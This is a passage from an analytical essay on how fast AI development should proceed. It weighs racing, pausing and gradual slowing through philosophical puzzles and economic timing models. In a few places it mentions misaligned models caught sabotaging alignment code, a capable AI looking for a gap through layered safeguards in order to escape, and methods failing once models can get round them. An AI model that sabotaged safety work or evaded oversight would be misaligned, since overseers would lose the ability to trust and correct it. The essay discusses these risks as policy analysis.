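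An essay from early 2026, *How hard a problem is alignment*, tries to put amounts of work on Olah's scale. With the help of chatbots, its author estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. Alignment has had perhaps 10,000 so far, though the estimates run from 3,600 to 27,000. Steam safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when the work was nearly done. Rocketry reached that point in about 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and a Moon landing seemed generations away. The author thinks alignment falls somewhere between the two and guesses that it is 10–20% done.

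If that guess is right, 40,000 to 90,000 person-years of work remain. A hypothetical field of 10,000 people would need four to nine years to do it. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would cover a useful share of that work, but would be enough to finish it only if the field was already close to finishing in time.

Apollo took well over a hundred times as much work as steam safety, so doubling the work on alignment would cover only about an eighth of the distance between them on a logarithmic scale. A modest delay therefore decides the outcome only if the difficulty of alignment falls in a fairly narrow range, just beyond what researchers would have managed anyway, because they would solve an easier problem without the delay and would need a longer one for a harder problem.

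AI could widen the band, since it now does much of the research. According to the essay, near-genius AI researchers might contribute millions of person-years within a few years, if people could trust their work. But experimenters have already caught misaligned models sabotaging alignment code, so people would have to check much of that work.

Anthropic's curve on Olah's graph has one peak, but a curve for the whole field may well have two. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. If each camp also has its own estimate of how much delay alignment needs, a legislator who gives both camps some weight should end up with a belief that has two peaks, even if each expert's belief has only one. Averaging the two estimates into one number hides those peaks. It would be better to ask the experts how likely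 one extra year is to be enough, then two, then five, and to average the answers for each length of delay.

### Miners, drugs and options that are never best

When the half measure is at its most attractive, with *h* = 50, it is still never the best policy in fact. If alignment is easy, racing is better, and if alignment is hard, stopping is. This suggests an argument against all middle policies:

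1. If alignment is easy, we ought to race.
2. If alignment is hard, we ought to stop.
3. Alignment is either easy or hard.
4. Therefore, we ought either to race or to stop.

A well-known puzzle shows that something is wrong with reasoning like this, even though the argument looks valid. The puzzle goes back to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980), and Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) gave it the form that philosophers now discuss. Floodwater is rising in a mine where several men are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have time to close one floodgate but not to find out where the men are.

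| | The men are in shaft A | The men are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | Ten saved | All die |
| Close gate 2 | All die | Ten saved |
| Close gate 3 | Nine saved | Nine saved |

If the men are equally likely to be in either shaft, closing gate 1 or gate 2 saves five men on average, and closing gate 3 saves nine. The rescuers should therefore close gate 3, even though they know that closing one of the other gates would save all ten. Closing gate 1 would be better only if they were more than 90% sure that the men were in shaft A.

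*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) sets out the same four steps as the argument about AI, using sandbags instead of gates. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block one or the other, but doing so would be a terrible decision. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the basic rule of logic that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" doesn't always hold for sentences like these. Other philosophers want to keep the rule and explain the puzzle differently. For policy it hardly matters who is right about the logic, because either way the rescuers shouldn't gamble ten lives to save one more.

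The option that will probably turn out best can still be the wrong choice, because it also matters how much worse the bad outcome is. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a blind crossing on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but a sensible driver slows down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even though the odds and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. In the AI example, suppose alignment is 70% likely to be easy. Racing would then probably turn out best, but with *h* = 50 it is worth 70 and the half measure 71.

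The cautious-looking option isn't always the safe one. In another version of the puzzle, an adviser who knows more about how water moves through the mine tells the rescuers what will happen. If they block neither shaft, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall, which will seal off A and flood B completely. If they block A, the sandbags will later give way and the water will divide between the shafts. Blocking A now loses one miner wherever the miners are, while blocking neither saves all of them or none. Blocking A has therefore become the safe choice, although the options look the same as before and the rescuers still don't know where the miners are.

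Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, makes the same point with medicine. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, retells Jackson's case and adds numbers. A doctor has three drugs for a patient. Drug B will certainly cure him, with unpleasant side effects. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him perfectly and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Feldman gives the perfect cure a value of 100, death −100 and the cure with side effects 75. Drugs A and C each have an expected value of 0, and B has 75. The doctor should prescribe B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

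Drug B is in the middle only in its result, which is better than death and worse than a perfect cure. It isn't a mixture of half of A and half of C, which would include half a dose of poison. The doctor trusts B because she knows what it does. Supporters of pacing sometimes present it as drug B, the choice for people who admit they don't know how hard alignment is. That description fits only if pacing works tolerably well when alignment is hard, and uncertainty about alignment is no evidence that it does.

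Feldman doubts that calculations like these can guide anyone in practice. Real doctors have far more than four options, since those in America can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, alone or in combination. Each choice could lead to thousands of different futures, and nobody can assign a value and a probability to all of them. That is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have computed the right AI policy, but a government choosing between a few policies doesn't need such a complete calculation. In the example at even odds, it only has to judge whether *h* is above 40, which would mean that the half measure brings more than two-thirds of the safety of a full stop. It can have evidence about that without knowing whether *h* is 47 or 52.

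### Slowing down in fog

Häggström's metaphor of a car near the Grand Canyon is an argument about *h*. He thinks that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 would bring almost none of the safety of stopping, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. Britain's Highway Code has a test for this in *Driving in adverse weather conditions*, which advises drivers in fog to "be able to pull up well within the distance you can see clearly".

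A car's stopping distance consists of the distance it covers before the driver reacts and the distance it covers while braking. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Aceable's *Low Visibility Driving Techniques*, written for learner drivers, gives a total of about 109 feet at 30 mph and 230 feet at 50 mph on a good road. Those figures imply that the driver takes a second and a half to react, and the same assumptions give these distances for Häggström's speeds:

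| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 83 metres |
| 85 km/h | 76 metres |
| 50 km/h | 35 metres |
| 5 km/h | 2 metres |

A driver who can see 50 metres ahead is safe at 50 km/h but not at 85. With 80 metres of visibility, 85 is just slow enough. In the fog Häggström describes, "you can hardly see your hand in front of you", so even a walking pace is too fast. His conclusion follows from assuming visibility that poor, so the dispute is about how well we can foresee the dangers of AI.

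For AI, the distance a developer can see is how much further capabilities can advance before a danger that tests can already detect becomes serious. The stopping distance is how much capabilities advance while testers confirm the problem, managers decide what to do and the company shuts down training. If all that takes five months, the company needs at least five months' warning. Halving the pace halves the progress made in those five months, which is enough if the tests detect the danger early enough but doesn't help if they can't detect it at all. Amodei's proposals address both distances. Outside evaluators may see further than the company does, and he writes that companies must ["slow down enough to navigate it safely"], which implies that there is a threshold.

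The metaphor also depends on what is hidden in the fog. If it is another car, slowing down helps even when the driver can't stop in time. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, so driving at 45 km/h instead of 90 removes three-quarters of it. Half the restraint then brings three-quarters of the benefit, which would make *h* 45. If it is the Grand Canyon, slowing down helps only if the driver can then stop in time, because the fall is just as deadly at 45 km/h as at 90.

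Even if the driver can't see the edge, slowing down gives the car more time before it gets there. From 900 metres away, it takes 36 seconds at 90 km/h, 38 at 85 and 65 at 50. Häggström makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's waiting period, assuming that six more generations of Claude remain before AI gets out of control and that nothing advances during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add 84 days, which he would welcome if stopping development weren't the alternative. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. That is about what Amodei hoped for, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, because research would continue with older models.

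His calculation counts the extra days only as extra life. Amodei wants them for research, which in the metaphor would mean that the fog lifts as the car drives on. Whether the fog lifts matters more than the exact speed, because slowing down only delays the fall a little unless the fog clears enough for the driver to see the edge in time.

The metaphor also leaves out any reason to be driving. In the full title of his April 2026 talk, *The fog is thick*, Häggström warned that the precipice may be near and that we are ill-prepared. Somebody who believes both should worry more about the edge than about arriving late. But if there is a seriously ill passenger in the back, stopping could harm them, so it matters how far away the edge is. Amodei thinks there are many such passengers. Even so, driving at 85 makes sense only if it is slow enough to stop in time, or if the fog is about to lift.

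### Which curve AI policy faces

One kind of evidence is how the benefits of safety work add up. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that in most fields people become safe by adding layers of precautions and patching the holes. Suppose AI has four such layers, and each catches half of the failures that get past the others. Two layers catch 75% of failures and four catch 94%, so half the layers bring four-fifths of the benefit. In this case the payoff curve is concave, and *h* is 48.

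But suppose AI safety depends on solving four problems, and any one left unsolved is fatal. Solving only two would then bring no safety. People who put alignment near P versus NP on Olah's scale tend to see it this way, as a missing discovery without which the rest is useless. Layers can also fail together, because a capable AI that wanted to escape, unlike a mechanical hazard, would look for a gap that ran through all four layers.

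It would therefore help to know whether methods that work on today's models keep working on more capable ones. If they fail a little more often with each generation, developers can notice the decline and slow down in time. If they work well until AI becomes clever enough to get round them and then fail all at once, developers get no such warning. Alignment researchers call this a sharp left turn. Olah has warned that a world where alignment is easy and one where it is impossible could look much the same to people who don't look hard. A long run of well-behaved models would be consistent with either. Researchers could learn more by secretly planting a fault in a model and seeing whether colleagues find it, then repeating the test with more capable models.

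Whether half the measure gives half the benefit also depends on the kind of harm. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and worse as capabilities grow. That sort of damage increases by degrees, so a slower pace should prevent some of it even if it can't prevent the worst. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare for a wider range of challenges than alignment alone. It rejects the belief, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment because humanity permanently loses power if it fails and AI will solve the other problems if it succeeds. If the paper is right, extra time is worth something even to those who think half-solved alignment is worth nothing, because society could use it to prepare for the other challenges. Someone who thinks the loss of control outweighs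 all of those challenges together will still see little benefit in a delay too short to solve alignment.

Finally, *h* depends on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, then *h* is high because the first years of delay are the most productive.

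Anthropic can test part of this claim. It described its 14-day wait as an experiment, so it could publish which faults its researchers find in each new model and on which day they find them. If nearly all the faults turn up in the first week, a much longer wait may add little. If researchers are still finding serious faults at the same rate on day 14, the wait is too short, and Anthropic should extend it until the rate falls. A low rate would be reassuring only if the researchers also found faults that colleagues had planted.

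## Compare with models of when to build advanced AI

The example with easy and hard alignment used invented values and a handful of policies. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models that take some of their numbers from incomes and death rates and let the amount of restraint vary freely. Economists call the best amount a corner solution if it is zero or the maximum possible, and an interior solution if it is anything in between. If good models kept giving interior solutions for the speed of AI development, that would be a real argument for pacing.

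### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, and each year brings a 1% risk of extinction. Society can switch the AI off at any point and keep what it has gained. It should do so when

v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

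How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
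|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

Running AI for 4.5 years is an answer about how far to go, not how fast, though it may look like a middle policy. Suppose a slower pace halves both the growth rate and the yearly risk. The ratio of growth to risk is still 10, so society should aim for the same level of consumption, take twice as long to reach it and run the same total risk on the way. Slowing down helps in this model only if it reduces risk by a larger proportion than it reduces growth.

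Jones's other model treats the risk as a one-off gamble that society either takes or refuses, so it allows no intermediate choice. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra money does. If Jones is right, accelerationists should talk less about wealth and more about cures, as Amodei does when he explains why he doesn't want to stop.

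Neither model includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which Jones calls an important omission. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the work to include it. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code could settle on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the corrected code finds cases where some pausing is best.

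Society can also reduce AI risk by spending money on safety instead of delaying development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. This is an interior solution for the size of the safety budget, and a government could adopt it at any speed of development. But spending is not always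 enough, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find cases in which people would do better not to build transformative AI at all.

### The life expectancy of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing and disease, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, considers only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence worked out and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now is better for them than never launching it if

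(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also lets the risk of a launch fall each year as safety research continues. Waiting another year is then worthwhile roughly as long as

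fall in launch risk during the year > chance of dying that year × chance that a launch would succeed

With 40 years left on average, the chance of dying is about 2.5% a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the two sides are equal when the risk is about 19%. Someone who starts at 20% should therefore wait eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. Bostrom tabulates the best delay for many such cases:

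| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Many of the best launch dates in these models are interior solutions, which fall between launching immediately and waiting indefinitely. This is because safety research brings diminishing returns while people keep dying at the same rate. Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very fast. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young, who are more likely to live to see a later, safer one.

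Many people will think it mad to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone. Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead* that he finds such accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that ordinary people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. The defence was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and that the implications of that part are worth working out. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and warns that his results are not a policy recommendation.

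Leaving out future generations changes the answer enormously. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks instead what gives humanity the best chance of surviving. The rule for when to stop waiting is much the same, but the chance that a person dies in a given year gives way to the chance that humanity is wiped out by something other than AI. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and research again removes a tenth of the AI risk annually. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk is below 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%, not eight months. Two people could agree about every fact in the model and still recommend delays that differ by a factor of 40. (Even on this view some risk is worth taking. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.)

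### Risk per year and risk per transition

Binder's model combines two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with each year spent at some level of technology. If existing AI models can help terrorists make a virus, each extra year with those models adds to the danger. Transition risk comes from the move to a new level, such as the chance that a much more capable model escapes control as soon as somebody builds it. Moving faster reduces state risk, just as running helps a soldier cross open ground under sniper fire, but it can increase transition risk, just as running through a minefield leaves the same number of mines and makes them harder to spot.

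Suppose the state risk is 1% a year. A dangerous stage then carries a 9.6% state risk if it lasts ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 18.2% if it lasts twenty. Halving the pace of development extends the stage from ten years to twenty, so it must reduce the transition risk enough to offset the added state risk. If the transition risk is 20% at full speed, the total risk is 27.6%, and half speed is safer only if it brings the transition risk below 11.5%. If the transition risk at full speed is under 9.6%, half speed can't be safer even if it removes the transition risk entirely.

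Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this kind of reasoning against the belief that slower is safer. If dangerous technology already exists, faster growth can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay for more safety. Many earlier models instead assumed that a society which stops developing is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high". Below that rate, slowing down reduces both wealth and safety.

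It is less clear how much this tells us about AI. The version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology, including those that protect people. Supporters of pacing want to slow AI capabilities while safety research continues, which is not sector-neutral. In the same version, acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself contributes to the danger, and people who want to slow AI usually believe at least one of those. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses an earlier version, also asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI mostly discuss the next 20 to 100. A society may well spend more on safety as it grows richer, but perhaps not within the year or two that recursive self-improvement might take.

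Whether a moderate speed is the safest depends on how the transition risk changes with speed. To add up risks of both kinds, it is convenient to use hazards, which convert to a probability by the formula 1 − e^(−total hazard). Say the state hazard is 0.01 a year and the dangerous stage lasts ten years at full speed, for a total of 0.1, while the transition hazard at full speed is 0.4. The probability of catastrophe is then:

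| Speed | If the transition hazard is the same at any speed | If the transition hazard is proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 39% | 39% |
| Half | 45% | 33% |
| A quarter | 55% | 39% |

If slowing down doesn't make the transition any safer, full speed is best. If the transition hazard falls in proportion to speed, half speed doubles the state hazard to 0.2 and halves the transition hazard to 0.2, giving the lowest total possible at any speed. At a quarter of full speed, the added state hazard from the extra years cancels the whole benefit. So a moderate pace can be the safest, but only for someone with reason to think that haste itself makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because tests are rushed or engineers never find out why the last model misbehaved.

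### A pause at the right moment

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November, adds safety research to both kinds of hazard. In this model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and

monthly hazard = (state hazard + transition hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of every later model. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating the top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control on the way. These are the group's judgments, not measurements. The danger rises so steeply that three-quarters of it falls in the last three months.

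The value of pausing for a month is

knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of the 18 months, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, since nearly all the danger is still to come and the current model is fairly safe. The value falls as development continues and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little time remains for new knowledge to help. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

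The best length for such a pause is either zero or as long as the company can manage, which Gan sets at 12 months because a rival would catch up after that. If one month's pause is worth taking, so is the next, because the new knowledge has made standing still less dangerous. Bostrom's model gives a limited delay even without a rival, because it counts deaths from other causes during the wait, which Gan's hazard doesn't include.

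Gan also examines steady slowing. One rule limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power instead of the usual 50%, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research turns out to achieve nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, since the company spends longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start that teaches nobody anything lowers it by 4.7 points. The company's supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, and it then hurries through the most dangerous stage faster than it otherwise would have. (That benefit could disappear if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, as in the right-hand column above.)

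Steady slowing looks much better when safety research works. The 7.7% rule also reserves a quarter of computing power for safety. Across ten assumptions about how safety research reduces risk, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15–71 percentage points, compared with 21–68 for a pause devoted to safety research. On these figures, neither is clearly better, and how the company uses the time matters more than whether it pauses or slows down.

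A third rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, except that companies must do capabilities research with the model from 21 months earlier, a far longer lag than his 60 to 90 days. This slows development most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag adds 16.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Across the ten assumptions, its effect ranges from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36. A much shorter lag should do less harm and less good, but the result suggests that a delay that mainly slows the late stages of development can increase the risk.

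Bostrom nevertheless favours pausing late. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the system they need to make safe, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, then slows to 5% again. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and people could choose both when AGI arrives and how long to wait before using it, they should follow the strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" by building AGI as fast as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

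That plan races to AGI and then stops, so it never moves at a moderate speed. Describing it by its average speed would hide the timing of the delay, which is what makes it work. If the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI, spending the same 1.3 years on slower development, with no pause afterwards, lowers it from 20% to 18.7%. Spending them on a pause after AGI arrives lowers it to 10.5%.

Whether to pause early or late thus depends on how much more researchers learn from stronger models and how much of what they learn from weaker ones stays useful. Gan also tests a case where stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, compared with 75% without a pause. Someone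 who isn't sure that they will recognize the right moment, or that anyone will still be able to stop when it comes, could reasonably pause early and accept the extra three percentage points of risk.

Bostrom's plan would also be hard to carry out. People would have to race to build the most dangerous system ever made and then leave it unused for more than a year. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, some of which apply to the one he proposes. For example, governments might exempt military projects, or companies might accumulate better chips and algorithms during the pause and advance suddenly when it ends. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be unwilling to pause again.

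### Learning from damage

The model that comes closest to recommending a gradual approach is by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Different sectors of the economy decide when to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster occurs, some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. A sector should adopt the new one when the damage it could do there is below a certain threshold. According to an equation in the appendix by Acemoglu and Lensman, that threshold rises with

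gain from the new technology ÷ (probability that it is dangerous × rate at which disaster would strike × chance that the sector can't switch back)

Years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is dangerous. If that probability starts at 50% and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster once every five years on average, it falls to 27% after five years without a disaster and 12% after ten. Sectors where mistakes do little harm should therefore adopt the technology early, while those where mistakes are serious should wait. Across the whole economy, the best path is gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose from adopting it too soon.

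This is a good argument for caution about putting AI agents in charge of banks or hospitals, but a much weaker one for training ever more capable models at a moderate pace. Learning is valuable here because society survives the disaster and can switch back in at least some sectors. If the first disaster is a permanent loss of control, nobody can act on what it taught them. Years without a disaster while models are weak may also be little evidence about strong ones.

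Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that when nobody knows how society will learn about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee. This result supports a speed limit, but not one fixed halfway between racing and stopping.

### Which assumptions lead to the middle

These models disagree less about mathematics than about what people lose by waiting and what they gain from it:

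| Assumption | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Slowing down reduces growth and yearly risk in the same proportion | No particular speed |
| Safety research achieves nothing, and each step is equally risky at any speed | Full speed, or never building it if the risk is too high |
| Waiting costs little and safety research works | The longest pause that is feasible |
| Safety research has diminishing returns, and people die while they wait | A delay of limited length |
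| Safety research works best just after a breakthrough | Full speed, then a pause |
| Haste makes each step more dangerous, and standing still is also dangerous | A moderate speed throughout |
| Disasters are survivable and teach people something | Slow adoption that speeds up |

Only the last two rows support anything like a steady, moderate pace. Amodei's main argument, that a year or two of extra research could greatly reduce the risk, belongs in the rows about safety research. It is a strong argument for delay if he is right about the research, but a pause would provide the same year or two. To show that slowing down is better than pausing, he needs a further premise, such as that researchers learn most from a steady supply of new models, or that haste is itself a large part of the danger. He relies most on the premise that a general pause is infeasible because others would carry on,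 which can't be tested in a model with only one decision-maker.

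## Allow for rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down makes nobody safer if a less careful rival builds the dangerous system instead, so a moderate delay can be worse than no delay. A moderate delay can still help if rivals slow down in response or if their own progress depends on copying the leader.

### Spending a lead

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless rival. If the careful company builds superintelligence first, without any delay, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each month it spends on safety beforehand lowers that by two percentage points. If the rival gets there first, the chance is 50%. (The figures are invented.)

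| The careful company's delay | Who gets there first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | The careful company | 20% |
| Three months | The careful company | 14% |
| Six months | The careful company, just | 8% |
| Nine months | The rival | 50% |
| Indefinite | The rival | 50% |

Racing is more than twice as dangerous here as a six-month delay, although people usually cite the lead as a reason to race. A lead only makes the world safer if the leader uses it to slow down. A delay that outlasts the lead by even a day loses all of that benefit, so a nine-month delay is no safer than giving up.

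Nobody knows exactly how long a lead is, and acting on the average of two estimates can be riskier than acting on either one. Suppose two equally credible analysts put the lead at three months and nine months. A company that waits six months, the midpoint, has an even chance of losing the race. Its chance of catastrophe is 50% if it loses and 8% if it doesn't, which averages to 29%. The chance would be lower if it waited three months (14%) or nine months (26%).

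*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues against a pause by the leading companies. Safety measures are costly, Decker writes, and a company can afford them only if it has some market power and is ahead of at least the trailing companies. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) His argument is a good one against a long pause by one company, but it also implies that a company with a lead should use it for safety.

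The lead may be too short to help much. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique by the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), says the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. At the rate in the example, even a full month would lower the risk only from 20% to 18%. Amodei rejects this account. In his second essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and so push the rest of the industry to adopt them.

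### Progress that piles up

A delay can also shrink because unused means of progress, such as chips or ideas, build up while a restriction is in force. Developers can use this stock, called an overhang, all at once when the restriction ends.

Suppose a company trains one model a year, each with twice the computing power of the last. Then a law forbids training for two years but allows the company to keep buying chips.

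| Year | Computing power without the law | Computing power with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | No new model |
| 2 | 4 | No new model |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

By year 3, the company has caught up completely. The law has also prevented the two models in between, in which testers might have noticed a problem while it was still small. In practice, the company probably wouldn't catch up completely, because engineers learn things from training big models that they can't learn from owning chips. A government could also limit the chips or lift the ban in steps, but a compromise may well leave out these extra measures.

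In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht observes that AI currently has little or no overhang in computing power, because researchers have made each breakthrough about as soon as the available chips allowed. Scarce chips have kept progress slow enough for people to correct mistakes as they go, and he worries that a pause could change that.

Delaying training can also let unused algorithmic ideas accumulate. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Companies would keep training later versions during the wait, partly to avoid this algorithmic overhang.

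### How many days a measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated what several partial measures would achieve. Lifland gives median estimates for the waits and the training delay, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
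| Starting to train the next model six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months to the first, 3.5–5 months to the second |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

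The estimates for the waits come from a simulation of recursive self-improvement. The forecasters run it with and without a restriction and compare the dates. They repeat this under many different assumptions, and the results vary widely. Lifland generously assumes that the 60–90 day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

A simpler example shows why a wait usually sets a company back by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a company needs six months to develop its next model with the current one's help, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The generation after that would then take three months. If the company waits two months before using the new model, it does a third of the work with the older model during the wait and the rest with the newer one in another two months. The work takes four months instead of three, so the two-month wait sets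 the company back one month. If each new model made research only 20% faster, the same wait would set it back ten days.

Häggström adds six 14-day waits to get a delay of 84 days, assuming that no progress happens during the waits and no overhang builds up. When Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model, 14-day waits delayed superintelligence by only 37 days. Häggström called his assumptions optimistic, and this result supports that.

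For the same reason, waits matter more later, when each model speeds up research more. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a cap slows progress immediately, while a wait has more effect in the long run. Leaving politics aside, they would use both.

Starting training six weeks late achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. Training then uses the methods improved over those six weeks, and the company recovers about 40 of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay that remains. Amodei called the late start "very substantial", and commercially it may be, since customers get the next model later. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work. Their work could easily matter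 more than a delay of two or three days.

The cap is the strongest measure in the table because it reduces research itself. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities, so a 15% cap would cut that by over three-quarters. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety. Even so, Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

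All these figures come from one group's view of how AI research works. If AI speeds up research less than the group thinks, waiting would achieve even less, but there would also be more time even without waiting.

### Whose lead it is

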